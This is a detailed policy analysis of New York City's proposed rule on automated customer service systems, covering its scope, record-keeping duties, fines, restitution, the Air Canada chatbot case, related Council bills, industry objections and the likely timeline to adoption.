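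## Who is covered, what records must be kept and how the rule would be enforced

The draft rule would cover almost every business that sells to consumers in New York City and uses automated systems to answer them. These businesses would have to keep records of how their automated conversations ended. Fines would start at only $525, so the effect on a large company would depend more on refunds, court orders and DCWP's ability to find violations.

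### Businesses and systems

The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is headquartered, Levine told reporters, according to Sundaram. DCWP's click-to-cancel rule for subscriptions similarly covers any business with a customer in the city, according to Newsday. Denise's internet provider would have to comply when she calls from Queens, even if its head office is in Denver and its call centre is in Manila.

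A national company often can't tell where a caller is, because people keep their phone numbers when they move. It could check the address on the caller's account, but it has no address for people who have never bought anything from it. Many companies might find it simpler to give every American caller the same "Press 0" option. The rule could then change what callers outside the city hear, although DCWP could not enforce it for them.

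Levine mentioned no minimum business size, so a bicycle shop with two mechanics would have the same duties as a national retailer. California's law, by contrast, starts at $500 million in revenue. The Consumer Protection Law covers only goods and services for personal, family or household use, so a restaurant owner stuck in her wholesale supplier's phone menu would have no claim. The rule probably wouldn't have covered the chatbot that Mamdani shut down either, since the city was giving business owners advice and not selling them anything.

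Sundaram's report mentions no exemptions. DCWP wrote several into its click-to-cancel rule, and businesses may well ask for the same ones here. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) exempts banks, other companies regulated by the state's Department of Financial Services, holders of local franchises, licensed operators of security alarms, and companies that sell service contracts. If DCWP copied that list, the customer service rule would not cover banks, whose customers gave the CFPB its clearest accounts of doom loops. It might also not cover Denise's provider, if that is the local cable company.

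A customer service system would count as automated if technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. A recording that thanks the caller and puts her straight through to an employee would not count, because the employee does nearly all the talking.

The rule is harder to apply to an employee who watches 30 chats at once and clicks "send" on replies that software has written. A company might also have an employee type "Hi, how are you today?" before the software takes over. The word "substantially" seems intended to keep companies from escaping the rule with a single greeting. DCWP could remove much of the doubt by stating whether it will count words, minutes or decisions.

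### What businesses would have to record

Chatbots Behaving Badly describes two kinds of records. The first is a log of interactions, which would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative such as an email address. The second is a set of totals that the business would compile at least once a year, including the number of automated interactions resolved without a single-step transfer and the number involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

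The first total resembles containment, but it would count only conversations that were "resolved", not all those that ended. The second total should include customers who come back because their first conversation did not help.

This hypothetical example shows how much the two totals would reveal. An online eyeglasses shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a year, which end as follows.

| How the conversation ended | Conversations |
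|---|---|
| The customer reached an employee | 2,500 |
| The chatbot solved the problem | 5,000 |
| Problem unsolved, and the customer came back within 72 hours | 1,000 |
| Problem unsolved, and the customer came back later | 600 |
| Problem unsolved, and the customer gave up | 900 |

The shop's containment rate is 75%, because 7,500 conversations ended without a transfer. The correct figure for the first total is 5,000, but the shop can't get that number from its software. It will record 7,500 if it counts every conversation without a transfer as resolved, or 6,500 if it leaves out those that customers followed up within 72 hours. Unless DCWP defines "resolved", two shops with identical chatbots could record very different figures.

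The shop's second total is 1,300 conversations. Of these, 300 come from customers who had received a good answer and returned with a new question. The other 1,000 come from customers who returned with the same problem unsolved, so the total misses 1,500 of the 2,500 failures. It would probably miss Denise. Max told her that the charge would drop off her next bill, so she has no reason to get in touch again until the bill arrives, long after the 72 hours are over.

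This total can improve when the service gets worse. If the shop made its chatbot so tiresome that 500 of the customers who used to come back within 72 hours gave up instead, the total would fall from 1,300 to 800, and a manager could present that as progress.

It is also difficult to match repeat contacts to the same customer. Denise tried the phone menu and then the chat window during one lunch break. Her provider would notice that she had come back only if both systems identified her, for example by account number, and the provider treated them as one system. A company that keeps its phone and chat records separate would find fewer repeat customers.

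Even so, DCWP can learn more from the two totals than from containment alone. An eyeglasses shop with 1,300 repeat conversations in 10,000 looks worse than a similar shop with 300, and the agency could reasonably ask the first one for transcripts. Surveying customers would be a better check. If that shop phoned 100 people chosen at random from the 7,500 conversations without a transfer, about 33 would say the chatbot had not solved their problem. They would include people who gave up, whom neither total identifies.

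The logs would not show whether an employee returned a promised call, so a company could promise callbacks, make none of them, and still have complete records. Adding a column for the time of each callback would fix this.

Chatbots Behaving Badly describes a duty to compile the totals, not to publish them. DCWP could subpoena the totals, but customers could not use them to compare internet providers before signing up.

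### Fines, and how to count violations

A business would pay $525 for its first violation, $1,050 for its second and $3,500 for each one after that, Sundaram reports. Levine said companies would first get a transition period to make the necessary changes.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* (2024) applied the same scale of fines to breaches of its rules on free offers, prize schemes and the size of the numbers in advertised prices. The agency used the scale again for click to cancel, and did not design it for doom loops. A company that kept thousands of callers in a loop would start with the same fine as a shop that printed part of a price too small. Under those earlier rules, a business that never answers the charge also faces the same fine as one that does.

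Four violations in a row would cost $8,575, with fines of $525 for the first, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 each for the third and fourth. How soon a company could owe that much depends on what counts as a repeat violation. Under the agency's penalty schedule for funeral businesses, as reproduced by American Legal Publishing (2016), each provision of the law that DCWP charges is a separate violation. Under the same schedule, a violation counts as a second or third only if the same business has already pleaded guilty, lost or settled a case over the same provision within the past two years. DCWP (2024) proposed the same wording on separate charges for its towing schedule, so this is probably the agency's standard language, and the customer service rule would probably follow it.

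On that basis, the $3,500 fine applies only after two earlier cases. A company that lost one case in March 2027 and another in April 2029 would pay $525 each time, because the cases were more than two years apart. Settlements count as earlier violations, so settling would not keep a company's later fines at the lowest level.

The same conduct could lead to very different totals:

| What DCWP charges | Calculation | Total fine |
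|---|---|---|
| One provision, in one case | 1 × $525 | $525 |
| Four provisions, in one case | 4 × $525 | $2,100 |
| One provision, in four successive cases | $525 + $1,050 + $3,500 + $3,500 | $8,575 |
| One provision, separately for each of 1,000 customers | 1,000 × $525 | $525,000 |

The standard wording refers to provisions, not customers, so DCWP would have to persuade a judge before it could collect the last of these sums. California's new law leaves the same question open, but its first fine can be nearly ten times as high.

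The fines would deter very little unless violations were counted by customer. In the earlier chatbot example, a button for reaching an employee cost $1,750 a week in staff time, and a first fine equals about two days of that cost. The company that used two tiers of service to reduce its refunds saved $9,000 a month, which is more than it would pay in fines for four successive violations.

### Refunds and court orders

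According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed, which could cost far more than the fines. In the version of the refund example where the manager was very hard to reach, the company owed honest customers $24,000 a month but paid them only $6,000, so it kept $216,000 of their money over a year. Repaying that amount would cost about 400 times as much as the first fine.

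Working out what each customer is owed is harder here than with subscriptions. Under click to cancel, a business owes whatever it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel, which anyone can calculate from a bank statement. There is no equivalent calculation for a doom loop, so DCWP would have to investigate each customer's disputed charge. To get Denise her $120, for example, it would have to establish that she returned the modem, a question her provider's chatbot failed to settle. A customer who lost time but no money might get nothing.

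Restitution also only returns the company to where it would have been had it behaved properly. A company with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would pay an average of about $21,650 in refunds and a first fine for the $216,000 scheme, which would still be very profitable. To remove the profit, DCWP would have to catch nearly every offender or win penalties much larger than $525.

DCWP has other ways to put pressure on a company. According to WilmerHale, an investigation may begin with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice that lists the alleged violations. If the case goes to court, the agency can ask for an injunction as well as money. An injunction could require Denise's provider to put a working transfer in its phone menu, and a company that disobeys a court order risks much heavier penalties than the standard scale allows. WilmerHale also warns its clients that DCWP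 has been willing to pursue individuals as well as companies, and executives who might have to pay personally have more reason to monitor how their chatbots treat customers.

### Blaming the machine

One provision of the draft, which has little to do with customer service, would apply to all the laws and rules that DCWP enforces. A business accused of a violation could not defend itself by saying that it had used or relied on technology. Chatbots Behaving Badly describes this provision as more important than the fines. Because DCWP also enforces workplace laws, the provision would also cover software that customers never see. For example, if a scheduling program gave fast-food workers too little notice of their shifts, the restaurant could not escape liability by blaming the program.

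DCWP had already taken this position on chatbots in its September warning, issued jointly with the city's Commission on Human Rights and Taxi and Limousine Commission. The warning explained how the agencies interpret existing law but created no new duties. A rule would bind businesses directly, and DCWP could cite it in court.

Air Canada has already tried to distance itself from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused his claim. Its policy, stated on another page of the website, was not to give the reduction after the trip.

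Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

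The decision does not bind courts in New York, or even other courts in Canada, and its legal basis differs from that of DCWP's draft. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, which implies that a more careful airline might have won. New York's provision would prevent businesses from blaming the machine, but care would probably still matter in a case about doom loops, because the business must have acted "unreasonably". The clothing store whose chatbot gave the wrong deadline for returns could not blame the company that built the chatbot, but it could still show that it had tested the chatbot's answers.

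A business that paid a fine or restitution could try to recover the money from its software supplier under their contract, but the customer would not have to wait for the outcome.

Moffatt had also kept a screenshot. Denise could save one of her chat, but few people record calls to a phone menu, so callers would depend on the company's records.

### Why DCWP needs a rule, and two bills that would change that

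Under the Consumer Protection Law, a practice counts as unconscionable only after a local law or a DCWP rule has described it with reasonable precision, so DCWP cannot sue over it as unconscionable until then. Businesses therefore don't have to guess what a vague word means. But a company that invents a new way to exploit customers without deceiving them can use it legally until the agency finishes a rule.

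The Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention (UNCAP) Act, introduced on 12 November, would remove that step and let DCWP go straight to court. The mayor had announced the change on 6 October as an amendment to the Consumer Protection Law (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act*, 2026).

If the Council passed the UNCAP Act, DCWP could sue Denise's provider over its doom loop even if the customer service rule were still a draft. But the agency would have to convince a judge that the loop was unconscionable without a rule to cite, and the provider could fairly object that nobody had warned it. The rule would still be useful because businesses would know from it in advance what to do, and because the bill alone would not create the presumption or require notice at the start of a conversation or record-keeping.

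The POWER Act (People and Organizations Winning Economic Relief) would let consumers, workers, tenants, small businesses and nonprofits sue on their own instead of waiting for a city agency to bring a case. The mayor's examples include tenant unions suing landlords over deceptive practices and taxi drivers suing lenders over unconscionable loan terms. The sponsor is Harvey Epstein, who chairs the Council's committee on consumer and worker protection. The city planned to introduce the bill on 8 October, and WilmerHale listed both bills as pending on 17 November.

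The right to sue might not help Denise much on its own, because a lawyer would charge more than $120 to read her file. State law already lets deceived consumers sue for their losses or $50, whichever is greater, but few people go to court over such sums. Many service contracts also require private arbitration of disputes, and a city law probably could not override those clauses.

The bill's provision letting nonprofits sue on behalf of their members and the public could matter more. A group such as Protect Borrowers might bring one case about thousands of small charges, and the arbitration clause in the provider's contract might not bind the group because it never signed the contract. Companies would then face possible lawsuits from nonprofits as well as enforcement by DCWP, which has limited staff. They would also face the risk of weak cases brought in the hope of a quick settlement.

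### DCWP's capacity to find violations

The law firm WilmerHale says that Mamdani has expanded DCWP's budget, staff and technical abilities, and that the agency has a new Research and Analytics Division. These resources should help DCWP handle the many logs the rule would produce. WilmerHale expects more investigations, and more sophisticated ones. It advises companies to list their customer service chatbots now and decide who would respond if the agency contacted them. WilmerHale sells legal defence, so it has an interest in making the regulator sound formidable, but its advice does suggest that companies are taking DCWP seriously.

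DCWP's record of enforcing an earlier AI law is less encouraging. New York City requires employers that use automated tools to choose among job applicants to have the tools checked for bias and to tell applicants about them. On 2 December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced this law. The agency had received only two complaints during the period under review, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined, according to Hoodline (2026). The auditors urged DCWP to route complaints better, review the technology more thoroughly and look for violations without waiting for complaints.

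The audit covered DCWP before Levine took over, so it is only a rough guide to what the agency would do now. Violations of the customer service rule would also be easier to notice than violations of the hiring law. Denise knows that she kept ending up back where she started, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software screened her out. DCWP should therefore get more complaints about chatbots than about hiring tools. But it received only about a hundred complaints about subscriptions in 2025, so it can't assume that it will get many about chatbots.

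To make complaining easier, DCWP worked with the city's technology office to build a complaint website for its click-to-cancel rule, as Novak reported in *Mamdani's New Website Lets You Report Businesses That Violate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). A similar form for doom loops would cost little to add. Hoodline described a Council bill to create an office that would run a complaint portal for problems with AI and recommend cases to city agencies. A portal limited to AI would leave out callers stuck in old phone menus that don't use it.

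The city can win large sums when it concentrates on one company. In September it announced a record $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). That money was for workers, and what each is owed is easier to calculate because delivery apps record every trip and payment. The customer service rule would give DCWP records of conversations, which are less exact than payroll records.

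Inspectors could easily find some violations without any complaints. An inspector can call a company, listen for a notice that the system is automated and try to reach a person. If two inspectors each tested 20 businesses a day, they could cover about 10,000 a year. Finding a doom loop would take more work, because the inspector would need an account with a real problem, such as a charge for a modem she had already returned, to see how the chatbot handles it.

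## Support, objections and the steps to a final rule

DCWP cannot fine anyone under the new rule until it adopts a final text. Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no sign that it had done so, and no revised draft. The agency scheduled a hearing for 19 November, but the searches found no account of it and no written comment from a named organisation. The city's websites may hold a fuller record. DCWP's *Public Hearings Comments* collects comments on past proposals and some hearing transcripts, and the agency will probably add material on this proposal.

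Businesses and consumer groups did argue over several similar measures in 2026, and many of their arguments would apply here too.

### Early reactions

The only public comment to attract attention came from the anonymous New Yorker who had to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system to leave a message. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the commenter would rather spend three hours in stopped traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway, in 95-degree heat without air conditioning, than return the pharmacy's call. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, the commenter had to go to the pharmacy in person or give up on the prescription. One complaint isn't evidence of how common the problem is, but this one involves a health risk, whereas DCWP's justification for the rule lists mostly financial harm.

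Lawyers who advise companies have reacted calmly. Alexei Klestoff of the law firm ZwillGen told the trade magazine Chain Store Age that laws like this one and California's would not end the desire to automate customer service. According to Davy, Klestoff said companies would need more workforce planning and would probably save less from automation. Two days before the scheduled hearing, WilmerHale advised its clients that comments and talks with the Council are most effective before a text is final, so some companies may well have filed comments.

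Rules of this kind seem to be popular. Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote California's law, called it "probably the most popular bill that I had last cycle", according to Slashdot. Politicians tend to praise their own bills, but few voters are likely to defend phone menus. Legislators still loosened the bill's time limit.

### The advocates' case

Protect Borrowers, which did some of the research behind the proposal, had been asking the city for more than a rule. In June, four months before DCWP published its draft, the group's legal director, Berkman-Breen (2026), argued in *A New Law for a New Era* that existing consumer protection laws have gaps or go unenforced, and that the federal government has abandoned its duty to protect consumers. The federal plan to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button remains unfinished, which supports his point.

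The draft would fill part of that gap, but only under the existing Consumer Protection Law, while Berkman-Breen wanted a new law. Customers would still depend mainly on DCWP to act for them. If the agency did not have time to pursue Denise's $120, the rule alone would not get it back.

Other advocates have supported similar measures. When the CFPB was planning its own rule, Consumer Reports recommended stronger standards for customer service and described the trouble people had with chatbots and phone menus, both of which DCWP's draft covers. In July, Susan Weinstock, the head of the Consumer Federation of America, praised the city's rules on subscriptions and junk fees and hoped other communities would copy them, according to the City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps*.

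No consumer group appears to have published a detailed criticism of the October draft, but it falls short of what some advocates have sought elsewhere. Elliott, the consumer advocate who wrote about the emptied PayPal account, argued in August for a right to reach a human. Under the draft, a busy company could offer an email address instead. The commentator Brinsa pointed out another omission, the lack of a record of whether an employee ever corrected the charge.

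### Vague standards and rigid ones

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, submitted testimony in October on the City Council's AI bills, not on DCWP's rule. In it, Tomkowitz objected that several bills would hold businesses to standards that are undefined or that an agency would write later. He wanted clear, objective and public standards before enforcement begins.

DCWP's draft avoids part of this criticism because the agency will publish its standards before enforcing them. But a business still could not tell from the text exactly when help stops being "timely" or a wait becomes "unreasonably long".

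A fixed number would make the limit precise, but companies that ask DCWP for one may like the result even less. Business groups criticized the five-minute limit in California's original bill as too rigid.

DCWP could instead keep the flexible standard and add a safe harbour, a level of service that always counts as compliance. For example, it might treat any wait of less than ten minutes as reasonable and require companies to justify longer ones. The promised transition period and a first fine of only $525 also limit what a company would lose by misjudging the standard in good faith.

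### Small businesses and ordinary software

Tomkowitz cited a Chamber report in which most of New York's small businesses were concerned about having to follow a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. The Chamber lobbies against such laws, and the finding doesn't show how much complying with them would cost.

The cost of DCWP's rule to a small shop would depend mostly on record-keeping. Suppose the two-mechanic bicycle shop's chatbot has 15 conversations a day for 300 days a year. Adding a notice and a callback form might take an hour. If the chatbot's supplier sorts the 4,500 conversations automatically, the annual totals might take another hour. If the owner has to read and sort them at one a minute, that would take 75 hours, which could easily cost more than the chatbot saves.

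DCWP could exempt small businesses from the record-keeping but still require them to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine and give them a way to reach a person. Copying California's threshold of $500 million in revenue would be a much larger concession, because it would also exempt many regional companies with thousands of customers. A small business could also avoid the rule by turning off its chatbot and having people answer the phone.

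Tomkowitz also warned that two of the Council's bills, on chatbots and disclosure, might unintentionally cover routine software, ordinary business communications and common customer assistance tools. DCWP does intend to cover one kind of routine software, the phone menu. The objection is stronger for automated communication that nobody would think of as conversation, such as a text message announcing that a sofa has shipped or a help page with a search box. Customers gain nothing from a notice that a search box is not a person. DCWP could resolve the problem by excluding one-way notices and pages that only display information.

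Retailers also argue that automation often serves customers well. In comments to the FCC about its proposal on foreign call centres, the National Retail Federation (2026) wrote that AI tools and self-service resolve many problems faster and with less effort, and that retailers trace problems to their source, which reduces the need for customers to contact them. DCWP's draft would still allow all of this. If a retailer's chatbot solves most problems, few customers would probably press 0, so the rule would cost the retailer little. Companies that save money when customers give up would face higher costs.

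### One company and several rulebooks

Tomkowitz also warned that city AI rules could impose conflicting obligations on companies that operate in several places. Industry groups raised similar concerns about DCWP's click-to-cancel rule. NetChoice (2026), which represents online businesses, called New York State's subscription law the strictest in the country and wanted the city's penalties to match the state's. Tech:NYC (2026), which represents the city's technology companies, asked for exemptions or special treatment for heavily regulated industries.

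Different rules do not necessarily conflict, however. For example, callers in Los Angeles and Queens might both ask a national furniture chain for a person when the queue is 50 minutes long. California's law would require the chain to try to connect the Los Angeles caller within 15 minutes or offer an appointment. Under New York's draft, an email address would probably be enough for the Queens caller.

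If the chain offers both callers a callback at ten the next morning, it probably complies in both places, since a callback at a stated time is one of New York's seven alternatives. It would still have to keep extra records for New York, so following two compatible sets of rules costs more than following one.

Companies already design single subscription systems to meet all the applicable rules. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend finds this increasingly necessary for national subscription businesses, because California, Colorado, Minnesota, Massachusetts and New York each have their own rules.

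Tech:NYC pointed out that federal privacy rules may require a company to verify a customer's identity before changing an account, which could conflict with a strict reading of one-click cancellation. DCWP's customer service draft raises less of a problem because pressing 0 only puts the caller in a queue, and the employee who answers can ask for identification. A phone company would have a harder time defending a requirement to enter an account number before joining the queue, because that would shut out people without an account, like one of those in the CFPB's report.

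### Shorter hours and longer queues

Klestoff's prediction of lower savings assumes that companies will add staff. The draft also gives them cheaper ways to respond.

Suppose a retailer's phone line is open 50 hours a week. Its ten employees can handle 60 calls an hour, and 50 callers an hour ask for a person. The retailer then adds a prominent "Press 0" option, and 70 callers an hour ask for a person. Hiring two more employees at $30 an hour each would cover the extra calls and cost $3,000 a week. If the retailer hires nobody, the queue grows until it is unreasonably long, and the retailer can then give about 500 callers a week an email address instead. It could also close the phone line at one o'clock and play afternoon callers a recording of its opening hours, which is another of the seven alternatives.

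Specific wording in the final rule could prevent this. For example, DCWP could require larger companies to let customers reach a person during regular business hours, as California does.

It could also limit how often a business may offer an alternative, much as Spain lets companies answer only 5% of calls late. With a limit of 10%, the retailer could send 350 of its 3,500 weekly callers to email. If it sent 500, it would exceed the limit and have to hire someone or solve more problems before people called. The logs in DCWP's draft already separate customers who received an alternative from those who reached a person, so the agency could check compliance without collecting new data.

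Promised callbacks could give companies another way to avoid the rule. A reader commenting on Slashdot's report about California predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then say the customer didn't pick up. The logs in DCWP's draft would not be enough to settle a dispute over whether the customer missed the call.

### Possible legal challenges

Opponents of similar measures have made legal arguments, including one about agency authority, that could also be used against DCWP's rule. In comments on the FCC's call centre proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the federal law on carriers' practices is "not a roving mandate to overhaul call-center operations and personnel decisions". A company might argue that DCWP's power over deceptive and unconscionable practices in the sale of goods and services does not extend to how a business staffs its phones.

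DCWP would have a reasonable answer, because the draft concerns what a business promises its customers and whether it keeps the promise. It does not tell a company how many people to employ, where to employ them or how many minutes callers may wait. If the final text set opening hours or a limit on alternatives, it would protect customers better but come closer to regulating operations, which would strengthen the Chamber's argument.

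Another argument is about which businesses the city can regulate. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that the geographic scope of click to cancel will depend on how closely a business is connected to the city, and that nobody has tested this yet. The proposed customer service rule would raise the same uncertainty for a company in Denver whose only link to New York is a few customers in Queens.

Companies could also claim that the rule conflicts with state or federal law. The telecommunications industry cited federal law in seeking an exemption from the click-to-cancel rule but did not get one. To challenge the customer service rule this way, companies would have to find a law that prevents them from telling customers they are dealing with a machine or from offering a way to reach a person.

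None of these objections relies on free speech or on the constitutional limits on local regulation of interstate commerce.

### Federal efforts to override local AI rules

Congress could overrule the city. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The order cannot repeal a city rule by itself. In testimony the Chamber published in late October 2026, Tomkowitz said federal policymakers were still considering AI frameworks, which suggests that Congress had not passed a general override by then.

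DCWP's broad definition could help the rule survive a federal ban on state and local AI rules. The House's version of the ban exempted requirements that applied equally to comparable systems without AI, and DCWP would impose the same duties on a 1990s phone menu as on a new chatbot. If Congress did override the rule for AI, the duties might remain only for systems without it. Companies would then have a reason to replace their phone menus with AI agents, whether or not the agents worked better.

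### The steps under the City Charter

Section 1043 of the New York City Charter, the city's basic law, sets out how an agency makes a rule. For a rule like this one, the steps are as follows:

1. The city's Law Department reviews the draft. It checks that the draft serves the purpose of the law behind it, does not conflict with other rules and is as narrow as practicable. The Mayor's Office of Operations checks that the language is plain, that the drafting minimized compliance costs, and whether businesses get a chance to fix a violation before paying a fine.
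2. The agency publishes the full text at least 30 days before the hearing or the deadline for comments, whichever comes first.
3. It takes written comments, normally holds a hearing and makes the comments public.
4. It considers the comments and may revise the text. Changes that respond to comments do not require another round of consultation.
5. It publishes the final rule with an explanation and sends a copy to the Council, which does not vote on it.
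6. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, unless the agency finds a substantial need to act sooner and the mayor agrees.

DCWP scheduled its hearing for 30 days after it published the draft, the shortest gap the Charter allows. It can now make the rule stricter or looser without restarting the rulemaking process, provided the changes respond to comments. For instance, the anonymous pharmacy customer's comment might support giving callers a right to leave a message, instead of letting the business choose among the seven alternatives.

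These steps matter because a court can strike down a rule on procedural grounds, as happened to the FTC's click-to-cancel rule.

### When the rule could take effect

Levine tied the starting date to the volume of comments, but two recent DCWP rules offer a rough guide.

DCWP proposed its click-to-cancel rule on 8 April 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York City Proposed Click to Cancel Rule Marks First Municipal Effort* (2026). It announced the final rule 63 days after the hearing and gave businesses another 83 days to prepare, so the process took 176 days from proposal to effective date. At that pace, DCWP would finish the customer service rule around 21 January 2027, and the rule would take effect on 14 April.

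The junk fee proposal has moved more slowly. DCWP published it on 8 July (Orrick, *NYC moves to ban ‘junk fees,’ finalizes rule easing subscription cancellations*, 2026), and it was still pending on 17 November, 102 days after its hearing. If the customer service rule moved no faster, it would still be a draft on 1 March 2027.

| Pace | Final text | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest under the normal procedure, if DCWP publishes on 7 December | 7 December 2026 | 6 January 2027 |
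| Same as click to cancel | About 21 January 2027 | About 14 April 2027 |
| No faster than junk fees, with the same 83 days to prepare | After 1 March 2027 | After 23 May 2027 |

Under the normal procedure, DCWP would have had to publish the final text by 2 December for the rule to be in force on 1 January, when California's law takes effect.

Mid-April looks optimistic because the customer service rule has no state statute to follow. DCWP also has yet to finish the junk fee rule, and it may now have to write rules for a ban on personalized pricing, the practice of using customers' data to set the price each one sees. WilmerHale reports that the Council has passed the ban, which DCWP supported.

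A rule's effective date can also change after it is published. In August, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) proposed changing the effective date of a debt collection rule from February, which required another hearing in September.

Fines would start even later, because Levine has promised a transition period. Sundaram does not say how long it would last. If the rule took effect on 14 April and the transition lasted 90 days, DCWP would not begin fining companies until mid-July, almost nine months after it announced the proposal.
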